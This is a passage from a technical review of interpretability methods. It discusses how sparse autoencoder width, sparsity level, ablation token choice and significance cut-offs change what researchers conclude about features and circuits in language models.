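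Two things can stop the splitting earlier. First, activations that lie on the same line outward from the SAE's constant term can share a latent. When Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points arranged in a cross, only four latents were active, one for each arm. Second, the penalty limits splitting because another latent can lower the loss only if some activation's reconstruction error exceeds $\lambda$. A stronger penalty therefore stops the splitting sooner, which fits the plateau Bereska and colleagues found. Activations in a language model are presumably much less tidy than a cross, so the limit could be far beyond any width researchers use.

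Dorrell's analysis also explains why broad concepts disappear. An optimal dictionary can't contain a "labrador" latent that is active only when a "dog" latent is active, unless the two directions are identical. Replacing "dog" with a separate latent for each breed avoids this problem, because no two breed latents are active together. The absence of a "dog" latent from a wide dictionary is therefore not evidence that the model lacks a general concept of dogs.

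The theory describes an ideal dictionary with this type of penalty, so it may not carry over to TopK or JumpReLU SAEs. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in a trained GPT-2 dictionary with the older penalty, and none violated the condition that rules out such pairs.

### Which claims depend on the width?

If the researcher in the Gemma study finds a latent that is active on true statements, she can say only that a dictionary of 64,000 latents contains one. In a dictionary of 16,000, the corresponding latent might also include part of a correlated concept, such as a confident tone. In a dictionary of one million, it might split into one latent for true statements about cities and another for true statements about animals. To say that the model has a feature for truth, she would need to find a similar latent at several dictionary sizes, or show by intervening that the latent's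 direction affects the model's answers.

A claim that the model has no feature for something is weaker still. The dictionary may be too narrow to include it, as with "make sure", or the concept may be split across several latents that each look unimportant. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains that when latents are tested one at a time, each part of a split concept scores lower than a single latent would, so it is less likely to pass a fixed threshold. The paper gives this as a reason why fewer latents passed in a Llama model with 32,768 latents than in a Gemma model with 16,384, but the two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of width. A probe trained directly on the activations avoids the problem because it can detect the information even if no latent corresponds to it.

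Counts and shares of latents apply only to the dictionaries that produced them. Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026), in *Med-SegLens*, compared models that outline brain tumours in scans, and reported that the model trained on adults shared 58.9% of its latents with the one trained on children. They tried dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as wide as the activations. The smallest gave broad latents that were hard to interpret, and the largest had many latents that were never active, so they used 16 in all their experiments. This is a sensible way to choose a width, but readers can't tell from it what the shared percentage would be at 8 or 32.

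Karne repeated the comparison of sentence versions with 262,000 latents instead of about 16,000. The overlaps kept the same order, from alphabet down to meaning, and the curves across layers kept nearly the same shape. The overlaps were lower throughout, which Karne attributes to sparser activation in the wider dictionary. Splitting could also lower them, since two versions of a sentence can share a broad latent but activate different narrow ones. The average overlap of 0.39 between sentences that share only their meaning therefore depends on the width.

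The same study tested whether automatically written descriptions of latents hold across languages. At layer 53, latents whose descriptions named a topic were inactive on 30.1% of Serbian versions of a sentence, compared with 7.3% of English rewordings. Karne checked the overlaps with wider dictionaries, but not these failure rates. The narrower latents in a wider dictionary might fail more often, so the percentages apply only to the smaller dictionary.

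## Is there a right level of sparsity?

Anyone training a dictionary has to choose its L0, the average number of latents active per token, as well as its width. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free setting that trades a short, readable breakdown of each activation against an accurate reconstruction. Papers that propose a new type of SAE typically train it at several values of L0, plot reconstruction error against L0, and judge the type with the lowest curve to be the best. The curves in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), for example, form a Pareto front, meaning that no SAE on a curve can get sparser without reconstructing worse.

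On this view, any reasonably low L0 will do. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) aimed for an L0 between 20 and 50 and adjusted training until the SAE fell in that range. Early attempts gave values as far apart as 7,941 and 7.5, and the final SAE has an L0 of 31.4.

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE has a correct L0, and that one trained at the wrong L0 has latents that don't match the model's features.

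### What happens when the right answer is known?

Nobody can list the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from features they chose. Their smallest model has five features, each a direction perpendicular to the others. Each feature is present 40% of the time, so two are present on average. They call this average the true L0. One feature, which I'll call A, tends to occur with each of the other four (a correlation of 0.4), and those four are uncorrelated with one another.

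A BatchTopK SAE trained at an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained another at an L0 of 1.8, which is possible because BatchTopK fixes only the average L0 over a batch. They started this one from the correct answer to rule out a bad starting point as the cause of any errors, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each picked up some of A, but nothing of one another. When the correlation was −0.4 instead, they picked up a negative amount of A, and when it was zero, they picked up nothing.

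Negative correlations between features may matter most in practice, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect that if an SAE trained on a language model has too low an L0, its latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

Their larger model has fifty features, random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 11, the SAE again recovered every feature. At an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of other features, and the latents for the most common features were worst affected. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

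The way L0 changes during training also matters. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered L0 from 20 to 11, the SAE learned the correct features, but when they raised it from 2 to 11, many latents stayed wrong. Two SAEs with the same reported L0 can therefore differ in quality because of a training schedule that papers may not report.

### Why did the wrong dictionary have the lower error?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand whose latents are exactly the fifty true features, and ran it at an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error on 100,000 samples was 4.88. The trained SAE, with its mixed latents, had an error of 2.73.

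When eleven features are present and only five latents are available, the correct SAE leaves about six features out of the reconstruction. A latent that also includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own puts some of them back. In an example from one of their proofs, feature A occurs alone in 40% of activations and together with feature B in another 40%, and only one latent can be active at a time. The table gives the squared error for a latent that is purely A and for one made of six parts A and four parts B.

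| Latent | Error when A is alone | Error when A and B are both present | Average over all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure A | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Mixed | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Training minimises the average loss, which favours the mixed latent. Feature hedging in a narrow dictionary has a similar cause, but there the dictionary has too few latents, whereas here it has enough but too few can be active at once.

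Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this happens in general. If L0 is below the true value, some small step towards mixing always lowers the error, so training drifts away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. Their proof covers SAEs without constant terms, where mixing in any feature that sometimes occurs alongside a latent's own lowers the error, even if the two are uncorrelated. But the trained SAEs in the experiment mixed only correlated features. My guess is that a trained SAE's constant term can make up for a missing feature's average contribution, so mixing helps only when the features are correlated.

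This can make sparsity–reconstruction plots misleading. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran the correct SAE at many values of L0 and plotted its error beside that of SAEs trained at each value. Below the true L0 of 11, the trained SAEs always had lower error, even at an L0 of 1, where their latents barely resembled any true feature. A training method that found exactly the right features would therefore look worse on the plot than existing methods at low L0. This happens only below the true L0, so how much it has misled researchers depends on whether they usually work in that range.

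Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found a similar reversal between types of SAE in a much larger artificial model. The type with the best reconstruction, which picks latents one at a time to explain what the earlier ones left unexplained, was poor at recovering the true features, while the type that recovered them best had poor reconstruction.

### How could a researcher find the right L0?

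In a real model there are no true features to compare with, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest looking at the dictionary itself. If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, their directions should be more alike. The measure is the average similarity between pairs of latents:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left|\cos(d_i, d_j)\right|$$

Here $h$ is the number of latents and $d_i$ is the decoder direction of latent $i$. If two latents for perpendicular features each also contain 0.3 of a third feature, their similarity rises from 0 to $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$. If one contains 0.3 and the other −0.3, their similarity is −0.09. The absolute value stops positive and negative similarities from cancelling out. In the fifty-feature model, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

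Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, at many values of L0. As a separate check, they tested the SAEs on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks, using probes that can read only a few latents, such as 16. An SAE that gives each concept its own latent should do well on these tasks. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases that are flagged).

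In both models, probing worked best at an L0 of around 200. Below that, $c_{\text{dec}}$ soon rose sharply, as it had in the toy model. Probing alone would be weaker evidence, since more active latents carry more information whether or not they are clean. But this extra information wouldn't explain why probing performance fell again at higher L0, or why the two measures agreed on the same range of L0.

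Most public SAEs are much sparser than this. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso collected the L0 of SAEs listed on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and most were below 100. The options in the invented Gemma study (10, 50 and 150) are also all below 200. That doesn't prove they are too low, because the figure of 200 comes from different models and a different width, but the researcher has no dictionary with an L0 above 200 to compare them with.

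### Does the claim survive outside the toy world?

In both toy models, features are linear and perpendicular, and the dictionary has a latent for each one. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so that the directions could not all be perpendicular, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was still lowest at roughly the true L0. They didn't test nonlinear features.

In another test, the SAE had only 25 latents for the fifty features. The best L0 fell to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once, and even at that L0 the latents were partly mixed. So the right L0 depends on the width, and "the correct L0 for Gemma" is meaningful only for a specified dictionary. A narrower dictionary should generally have a lower L0.

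SynthSAEBench casts further doubt on the idea of a single correct L0. Its artificial model has 16,384 overlapping features, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies, and a true L0 of 34. The dictionaries have 4,096 latents, since real dictionaries probably also have fewer latents than there are features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained several types of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45 and tested each latent as a detector of its closest feature. No type exceeded an F1 of about 0.88 at any L0, while probes trained directly on the activations averaged 0.97. Raising L0 improved recall but worsened precision, a different trade-off from the one in the usual plots. For a later experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose an L0 of 25, below the true value of 34, as a good setting for most types.

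The decoder measure also has limits, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. At layer 5 of Gemma-2-2b, the curve is nearly flat over a wide range that includes its minimum. The figure of 200 comes from the "elbow", the point just before the curve rises sharply at low L0, and using the elbow instead of the minimum is another analytic choice. At layer 12, the minimum was around 200 for BatchTopK but nearer 250 to 300 for JumpReLU. They recommend the measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values, especially ones that are too low.

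Any single L0 may also be wrong for some latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how strongly training activations point along each latent's direction. A latent that mixes many features should respond weakly, positively or negatively, to almost anything, which widens the spread of responses around zero. At layer 12, the spread was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a second hump appeared at strong positive responses. They suspect that some latents became cleaner while others became active too often.

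If there is a right level of sparsity, the type of SAE matters. A BatchTopK SAE applies one threshold to all its latents after training, while a JumpReLU SAE has a separate threshold for each. JumpReLU SAEs did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at probing when L0 was high. In the toy model, their L0 also stayed near the true value over a wide range of penalties, so researchers using them may have more room for error in choosing the penalty.

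I think the toy models, a proof and the probing results give good evidence that L0 can be too low. There is also a hint of this in medical imaging. In *MedSAE* (2025), latents generally became more specific to one class, such as a diagnosis, as the balance of sparsity and reconstruction improved, but this trend reversed at very low L0. The evidence for a single correct L0 in a real model is much weaker.

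### What is feature absorption?

A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly without learning the latents a researcher wants. Suppose that 40% of activations represent a golden retriever, another 40% represent some other dog, and the rest represent no dog. The natural dictionary has a "dog" latent that is active on every dog and a "golden retriever" latent that adds what is specific to the breed. Golden retrievers activate both latents and other dogs activate one, so the average L0 is $0.4 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.2$.

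In a sparser solution, the "golden retriever" latent points along the sum of the two directions, and the "dog" latent stays inactive on golden retrievers. The reconstruction is still perfect, but L0 is only 0.8. Any penalty on active latents, however weak, will favour this solution.

This is *feature absorption*. Unlike in feature splitting, the general latent survives, but it doesn't activate on some of the cases it should cover. This is easy to miss, because a researcher who looks at the texts where the "dog" latent is most active will find only dogs and label it accordingly, even though it fails to activate on half the dogs.

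A truth latent could have the same problem. It might be active on true statements in general but not on true statements about capital cities, because a "correct capital" latent has absorbed them. Since the statements in the Gemma study are about cities, the researcher would then find no truth latent.

The proof's example with features A and B also favors absorption. B never occurs without A, so a dictionary with one latent for A alone and another for A and B together would have no error, even with one latent active at a time. It would do better than both rows of the table.

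### Are sparser dictionaries easier to interpret?

People usually want a low L0 because it should give latents clearer meanings. Zhang and Wang (2026) tested this in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* on 88 combinations of model family, SAE type and width. For each combination, they calculated the correlation between L0 and interpretability across SAEs.

To score a latent, they had one language model describe it from examples. A language model then saw only the description and three new texts, on which the latent's activation was low, medium and high, and had to put the texts in order of activation. One score counts the sets of three ordered entirely correctly, and the other counts correctly ordered pairs. They averaged these scores over all the sampled latents and over the most *dominant* quarter, the latents that make up the largest share of the total activation on a typical input.

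| Score | Latents | Higher L0, more interpretable | Higher L0, less interpretable | Significant at p < .05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three in order | all | 35 | 53 | 3.4% |
| All three in order | dominant quarter | 50 | 38 | 2.3% |
| Pairs in order | all | 34 | 54 | 4.5% |
| Pairs in order | dominant quarter | 52 | 35 | 6.9% |

Switching between the two scores made almost no difference, but changing which latents were counted reversed the majority. A study that averaged over all latents could report that sparser SAEs tend to be more interpretable, while one that looked at the dominant latents could report the opposite.

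I wouldn't believe either. About 5% of the correlations should be significant by chance, and that is roughly what Zhang and Wang found. They evaluated just over 600 SAEs, only about seven per configuration, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They conclude that the relationship is weak and inconsistent, and that the type of SAE, the training procedure and the model matter more.

The same study shows how L0 can interfere with other comparisons. Zhang and Wang reused training settings from an earlier benchmark for the SAEs they trained themselves. Across all the SAEs they evaluated, the median L0 was 49 for BatchTopK, 682 for JumpReLU and 1,383 for Gated SAEs, which is more than the number of dimensions in the activations. Dominant latents were significantly less interpretable than the rest in five of the seven types, but not in JumpReLU or Gated, and they suggest that the high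 L0 might be the reason. A reader who saw only the results by type could mistake an effect of sparsity for an effect of architecture.

### Are they more useful?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 also explains why steering with SAE latents often works poorly. If a latent mixes several features, adding its direction pushes the model towards combinations of features that never occur in training, such as a token that represents a dog, a cat, a bird and a fish at once.

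Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, covering three models, five SAE types and six values of L0, each with about 16,000 latents. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent and predict which texts would activate it. To measure steering, they had a language model judge whether the steered text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

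To compare the two scores, they used Kendall's rank correlation, which looks at every pair of SAEs and asks whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steers better. It is 1 if this is always so and 0 if it is so half the time. Over all 90 SAEs it was 0.30, which means that about 65% of pairs agreed. The result depended heavily on L0:

| L0 | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
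| 50 | 0.54 | .003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | .07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | .38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | .37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | .28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | .85 |

Someone who studied only SAEs with an L0 of 50 would conclude that interpretability is a good guide to usefulness, and the result would remain significant after correcting for six tests. At an L0 of 160 or above, they would have found no reliable relationship. However, each row contains only 15 SAEs, five from each of three models. Part of the correlation at 50 could come from one model scoring higher on both measures.

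These results also don't contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso. A strong correlation at an L0 of 50 means that the SAEs rank similarly on the two scores at that level, not that steering works better there than at 200.

Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token when amplified, which improved steering considerably. They report that the link with interpretability vanished after this selection, with a correlation of −0.07. But that correlation is between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selecting latents, not the steering score itself. An SAE that steers badly at first has more room to improve in percentage terms, so the more interpretable SAEs could still be better for steering after selection, despite the near-zero correlation.

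## At which token should a sparse autoencoder latent be tested?

After choosing a width and L0, the researcher in the Gemma study still has to test whether the model uses the truth latent she finds. The usual test removes the latent's contribution at one token and measures how much the model's output changes. The choice of token can affect the result, as it does when pooling for a probe, but researchers often use a rule to choose it.

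### How does the test work?

Ablating latent $f$ at token $t$, with a replacement value of zero, changes the residual stream $h_t$ to

$$h_t' = h_t - a_f\, d_f$$

Here $a_f$ is the latent's activation and $d_f$ is its decoder direction. To compare the model's next-token probabilities after the ablation, $p'$, with the original ones, $p$, Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, uses the KL divergence:

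$$\mathrm{KL}_t = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The KL divergence is zero if the ablation doesn't change the probabilities, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. For example, if there are three possible tokens and the ablation changes their probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the KL divergence is 0.085.

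A latent is usually active at many tokens. In published dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Noël found that a typical latent was active at about 100 tokens of the test text, though the number ranged from 31 to 367 depending on the dictionary. The usual rule is to test each latent at the token where it is most active. Noël traces this rule to neuroscience, where researchers characterise a neuron by finding the stimulus that activates it most strongly.

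Even if a researcher fixes the rule for choosing a token in advance, the token she tests can depend on the dictionary, because the activations come from the dictionary. Suppose that two dictionaries each have a truth latent. On "The city of Paris is in France.", the first latent has activations of 5.1 at "France" and 4.8 at the full stop, and the second has 4.7 and 5.0. Ablating either latent gives a KL divergence of 0.02 at "France" and 0.30 at the full stop. If she follows the usual rule and tests each latent where its activation is highest, she tests the first at "France" and the second at the full stop. The second then appears to matter fifteen times as much, although the two have the same effect at each token.

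### How often do dictionaries lead to different tokens?

Measuring this requires the same latent in several dictionaries, which is hard to arrange. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the same Llama 3 8B activations but from different random starting weights, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting weights than SAEs trained with the older L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

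Noël therefore trained six TopK SAEs from identical starting weights, on 12 million tokens each, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They differed in one training choice each:

- the decoder directions could move freely
- the decoder directions had to stay close to their starting values (a cosine similarity of 0.80)
- the same, but closer still (0.90)
- the learning rate was ten times lower
- 41 latents were active per token instead of 82
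- the training text came in a different order

Noël then took 240 latents that were active in all six dictionaries and compared the tokens where each latent was most active in the different dictionaries. On average, this token was the same in two dictionaries for only 13.9% of latents, though that is about four times the 3.5% expected from choosing at random among the tokens where a latent was active. When Noël repeated the experiment on Gemma-3-1B, the figure was 11.3%.

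Agreement fell as the test set grew. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 18.1% with 96 sequences of text, 13.9% with 384 and 10.0% with 1,536, and it also fell on Gemma-3-1B. More text usually makes a measurement more stable, but here it also adds tokens where a latent might be most active.

The disagreement also appears in Gemma Scope, the set of dictionaries that Google published for Gemma 2. Noël compared six of them, covering three widths and two levels of sparsity. They don't share starting weights, so Noël matched latents whose decoder directions were most similar. Across the 15 pairs of dictionaries, the top token was the same for 30% to 48% of matched latents. Agreement rose with similarity. In one pair, it was 11.2% for latents with a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.6, and 60.2% for near-duplicates with a similarity above 0.9.

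The Gemma Scope dictionaries agreed at least twice as often as the dictionaries that shared starting weights. Noël argues that dictionaries with the same starting weights are as similar as any that a researcher would compare, so their disagreement should be a lower bound. One possible reason for the difference is that Google trained the Gemma Scope dictionaries on billions of tokens, while the others were trained on 12 million. Another is that latents with the same starting point can drift apart. In the SAE whose decoder could move freely, the median cosine similarity between a latent's final and starting directions was only 0.23, so some of the 240 latents may no longer represent the same thing in all six dictionaries. The Gemma Scope figures are the better guide to how often researchers will face this problem.

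### How much of the disagreement comes from the token?

Different tokens would matter little if a latent had about the same effect wherever it was active. Noël tested each latent in all six dictionaries, at up to six tokens in each, and split the variance of the results into four parts:

- **Latent:** some latents have larger effects than others in every dictionary.
- **Dictionary:** some dictionaries give larger effects for every latent.
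- **Interaction:** the dictionaries disagree about which latents have the larger effects.
- **Token:** the same latent in the same dictionary has different effects at different tokens.

Suppose two latents have effects of 4 and 2 in one dictionary. If their effects are 5 and 3 in another, the second dictionary gives larger effects overall, but there is no interaction. If they are instead 3 and 5, the order reverses, which is an interaction. A large interaction would mean that a claim such as "this latent matters more than that one" holds only for the dictionary used to test it.

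If each dictionary is tested at its own top tokens, the interaction also includes differences between the tokens. In Noël's first measurement, only 49 of 5,436 combinations of latent and token were common to all six dictionaries, so Noël could not separate out the token differences afterwards. Noël then repeated the measurements at shared tokens. For each latent, Noël found its lowest activation across the six dictionaries at each candidate token, then selected the tokens where this value was highest. The latent is therefore active in every dictionary at every shared token.

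The table shows the interaction's share of the variance, with 384 sequences of text. Each row uses the same latents in both columns.

| Model | Latents | Each dictionary's own tokens | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 93 | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 53 | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Most of the apparent disagreement about these latents came from testing them at different tokens. The 0.0% means only that the interaction was too small to detect, because the method can produce negative estimates, which Noël sets to zero. An earlier draft tested latents at each dictionary's own tokens and concluded that a latent's importance isn't a property of the latent. Noël withdrew that conclusion after measuring at shared tokens.

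The interaction was a fairly small part of the variance even before this correction. In Noël's first experiment on Gemma-2-2B, with 96 sequences, the token accounted for 67.4%, the latent for 16.9%, the interaction for 12.5% and the dictionary for 3.2%. Each dictionary was tested at its own tokens, which inflates the 12.5%, but the 67.4% comes from comparing effects of one latent within one dictionary.

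This makes a test at a single token unreliable, even for a researcher who uses only one dictionary. The reliability of a ranking of latents is roughly

$$r = \frac{v_{\text{latent}}}{v_{\text{latent}} + v_{\text{interaction}} + v_{\text{token}}/n}$$

where each $v$ is a share of the variance and $n$ is the number of tokens averaged. With the shares above, $r$ is 0.42 for six tokens and 0.17 for one. A ranking of latents from one token each would therefore mostly reflect which tokens the researcher happened to use.

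Noël couldn't explain why some tokens give larger effects. The token's position in the text, the latent's activation there and that activation's rank among the tested tokens together explained only 0.5% of the variation. So there is no reason to think that, among a latent's top few tokens, the one where it is most active shows its true effect better than the others.

### Does using shared tokens solve the problem?

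Noël's rule for choosing shared tokens is also an analytic choice, and it could favour the result. A token where the latent is strongly active in five dictionaries but weakly active in the sixth ranks below one where it is moderately active in all six, so the rule avoids the tokens on which the dictionaries differ most. Noël raised this objection and tested a second rule, which pools every dictionary's top tokens, keeps those where the latent is active in all six, and ranks them by average activation. On Gemma-2-2B the interaction was again 0.0%. On Gemma-3-1B it was 6.3% instead of 2.4%, still below 11.9%, but only 36 latents remained and the gain in reliability was no longer distinguishable from zero.

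Both rules need tokens where the latent is active in all six dictionaries. Under the first rule, only 55% of the tested latents on Gemma-2-2B and 35% on Gemma-3-1B had such tokens. The excluded latents seem to be those for which the token matters most. Before Noël excluded any, the interaction at each dictionary's own tokens was 18.4% and 24.8%, about twice the figures in the table. Noël concludes that the measured benefit is a lower bound. But nobody has shown that a common token would make the dictionaries agree on the excluded latents, and some of these may be different features in different dictionaries.

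Testing latents at shared tokens also ignores the pattern of tokens where each latent is active, which is part of what distinguishes one dictionary from another. This is appropriate for asking whether two latents do the same thing in the same place, but an average over all of a latent's active tokens may be better for asking how much it matters across ordinary text. Noël suggests reporting either a distribution over tokens or an average weighted by activation, whichever is more stable across dictionaries.

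In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) averaged the effect of ablating each latent over the tokens where it was active in 4,096 short texts. They studied latents that respond to a single word and its variants, and left out any active at fewer than five tokens. In 178 of 208 layers, drawn from seven combinations of model and SAE type, ablating these latents lowered the model's score for the word significantly more than ablating random latents of similar activation. This result doesn't depend on a single top token, although each dictionary still determines which tokens enter the average.

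The same study suggests that other differences between dictionaries remain. After the ablation, the model's other activations at the same layer still pointed to the word for 96% to 98% of latents in Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for Llama models, and for 62% to 71% in Gemma Scope on the two Gemma 2 models. These figures can't show that the type of SAE is responsible, since the two sets cover different models and Gemma Scope reached 91% on Gemma-3-1B. When Cho and colleagues compared types of SAE on the same Gemma models, BatchTopK latents had larger effects than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU latents for the same words. But when the SAEs differed only in the activation function, JumpReLU latents had larger effects than TopK latents. They suspect that other parts of the training, such as the text or the width, explain the first result.

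Studies must also choose the tokens at which to measure the effect. Ablating a latent at one token can change predictions at later tokens, because attention carries information forward. Noël measured the effect three tokens later as a fraction of the effect at the ablated token. In Gemma-2-2B, this fraction was 0.38 at layer 5, 0.36 at layer 12, 0.08 at layer 19 and 0.02 at layer 24. A study that measures only at the ablated token would miss much more of a latent's effect in an early layer than in a late one.

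### Should the effect be divided by the size of the change?

Ablating a strongly active latent changes the residual stream more than ablating a weakly active one. Suppose ablating one latent changes the residual stream by a vector of length 4 and gives a KL divergence of 0.10, while ablating another changes it by a vector of length 15 and gives 0.30. The second latent has a larger total effect but a smaller effect per unit of change (0.020 against 0.025).

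The choice of token can reverse a conclusion. Noël compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's latents with latents of similar frequency from an untrained dictionary of random directions. For each pair of one trained and one random latent, Noël divided the trained latent's effect by the random one's, and took the median of these ratios. A ratio above 1 means the trained latents have larger effects.

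| Measure | Median ratio | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.683 | 0.459 to 0.961 | .039 |
| KL divergence per unit of change | 1.687 | 1.171 to 2.498 | .011 |

The first row suggests that rare trained latents matter less than random directions, and the second suggests that they matter more. Both rows use the same 40 trained and 35 random latents, and both results are statistically significant.

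The raw effect measures how much the model's prediction depends on the latent at its actual strength, while the effect per unit measures how sensitive the prediction is to the latent's direction. Noël recommends the effect per unit for comparisons because rare latents change the residual stream much less. The median change was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of latents and 14.76 for the most frequent tenth.

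Dividing the KL divergence by the length of the change may not fully correct for differences in length. For small changes, the divergence grows with roughly the square of the length, so doubling the length about quadruples the divergence and still doubles the divergence per unit of length. Comparing latents that make changes of similar size, as Cho and colleagues did with their random controls, avoids assuming any particular relationship between length and divergence.

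Dictionaries can give different steering results even at the same steering strength. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports steering a model of astronomical images with directions from 15 dictionaries, all at the same strength. Every dictionary did better than a random direction, but the differences between random seeds were larger than the effect that a study with one dictionary would have claimed. How well a dictionary reconstructed the activations didn't help predict how well it would steer.

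### Should the first token count?

Language models like Gemma place a special marker at the start of every text. The activation at this marker is unusually large, and SAEs reconstruct it badly. Noël found a cosine similarity of 0.44 between the activation and its reconstruction there, compared with about 0.93 at other tokens. This can spoil any statistic that pools all tokens, such as explained variance:

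$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For one Gemma Scope dictionary, the score was 0.863 without the first token and −3.5 with it. A reader who saw only the second score would think the dictionary was much worse than guessing the average.

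Noël also writes that the handling of special tokens can reverse a comparison, but this example concerns the reconstruction score of a single dictionary, not a comparison between latents. The handling of special tokens could still affect which token is chosen for an ablation. If a latent is most active at the opening marker, the usual rule would test it at a token that contains no text.

### Do papers report the token?

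Noël examined five papers that set a single latent to zero and measure the size of the effect: those by Bricken and colleagues, Templeton and colleagues, and Cho and colleagues, plus *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) and *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). Noël concludes that none of them reports the token position of the measurement, although the audit itself lists Templeton and colleagues as using one hand-picked token.

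The papers themselves support a weaker conclusion. Gao and colleagues fit Noël's description best. They ablate each latent "at a particular token index" and measure the effects over 16 tokens, but don't explain how they choose the index. Marks and colleagues do explain their approach. They treat a latent at each token position as a separate component. When their sentences follow a template, they average each component's effect over the examples. Otherwise, they add up the effects across positions before averaging over the examples. Cho and colleagues state that they average over all active tokens, though Noël may have read an earlier version of their paper.

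The audit also found that none of the five papers mentions dividing effects by the size of the change. This matters less for Gao and colleagues, who measure how concentrated a latent's effects are on a few vocabulary items, because their measure stays the same if every effect doubles.

Noël stresses that the audit covers only what papers state, and that researchers may have applied controls without describing them. The audit also can't show whether any of the five papers would have reached a different conclusion at other tokens. The evidence that token choice matters comes from Noël's own experiments, which cover two Gemma models and, for the six-dictionary comparison, one layer in each. Noël couldn't test the benefit of shared tokens on Google's dictionaries because the calculation requires dictionaries with the same starting weights, and no public set meets that requirement. Anyone with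 more computing power could repeat the experiment with longer training.

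## What makes a component count as important?

Ablating a latent, an attention head or a connection gives the researcher a number that measures its effect. To claim that the component matters or belongs to a circuit, she needs a rule for turning that number into a yes or no. Several rules are defensible, and the number itself depends on how she did the ablation.

### How does a score become a yes or no?

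Suppose the researcher in the Gemma study ablates six attention heads one at a time. The logit difference falls by 0.30, 0.22, 0.11, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.05 of its original value, and these drops add up to 0.85.

| Rule | Cut-off it implies | Heads kept |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every effect of at least 0.10 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Keep the largest effects until they cover 80% of the total | a running total of 0.68 | 4 |
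| Keep every effect at least a quarter as large as the largest | 0.075 | 5 |

Changes in the measurements affect these rules differently. If another metric halved every effect, the fixed cut-off would keep two heads instead of three, while the other rules would keep the same heads. The 80% rule is sensitive to small effects. If the researcher also tested 20 heads with an effect of 0.02 each, the total would rise to 1.25 and the rule would keep 14 heads. The quarter rule depends heavily on the largest effect. If that effect were 0.40, the cut-off would rise to 0.10 and the rule would keep three heads.

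Another rule keeps effects more than two standard deviations above the mean. For these six heads that cut-off is about 0.32, so none passes. GPT-2 small, an older model that many circuit studies use, has 144 heads. If the other 138 had no effect, the cut-off would fall to about 0.07 and five heads would pass. Whether a head passes then depends on how many irrelevant heads she tested alongside it.

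Published methods use different rules to decide which components count as important. *IBCircuit* (2026) sets a maximum number of components and chooses the cut-off to match. ACDC, a widely used algorithm, goes through a model's connections and removes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a cut-off. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC finds substantially different circuits when it visits the connections in a different order, even with the same cut-off. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tries a range of cut-offs for ACDC, filters the results by size and faithfulness, and has a person pick one value per model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used a cut-off relative to the metric, which admitted no circuit in 52.3% of specifications, with rates from 0.3% to 77.9% depending on the metric.

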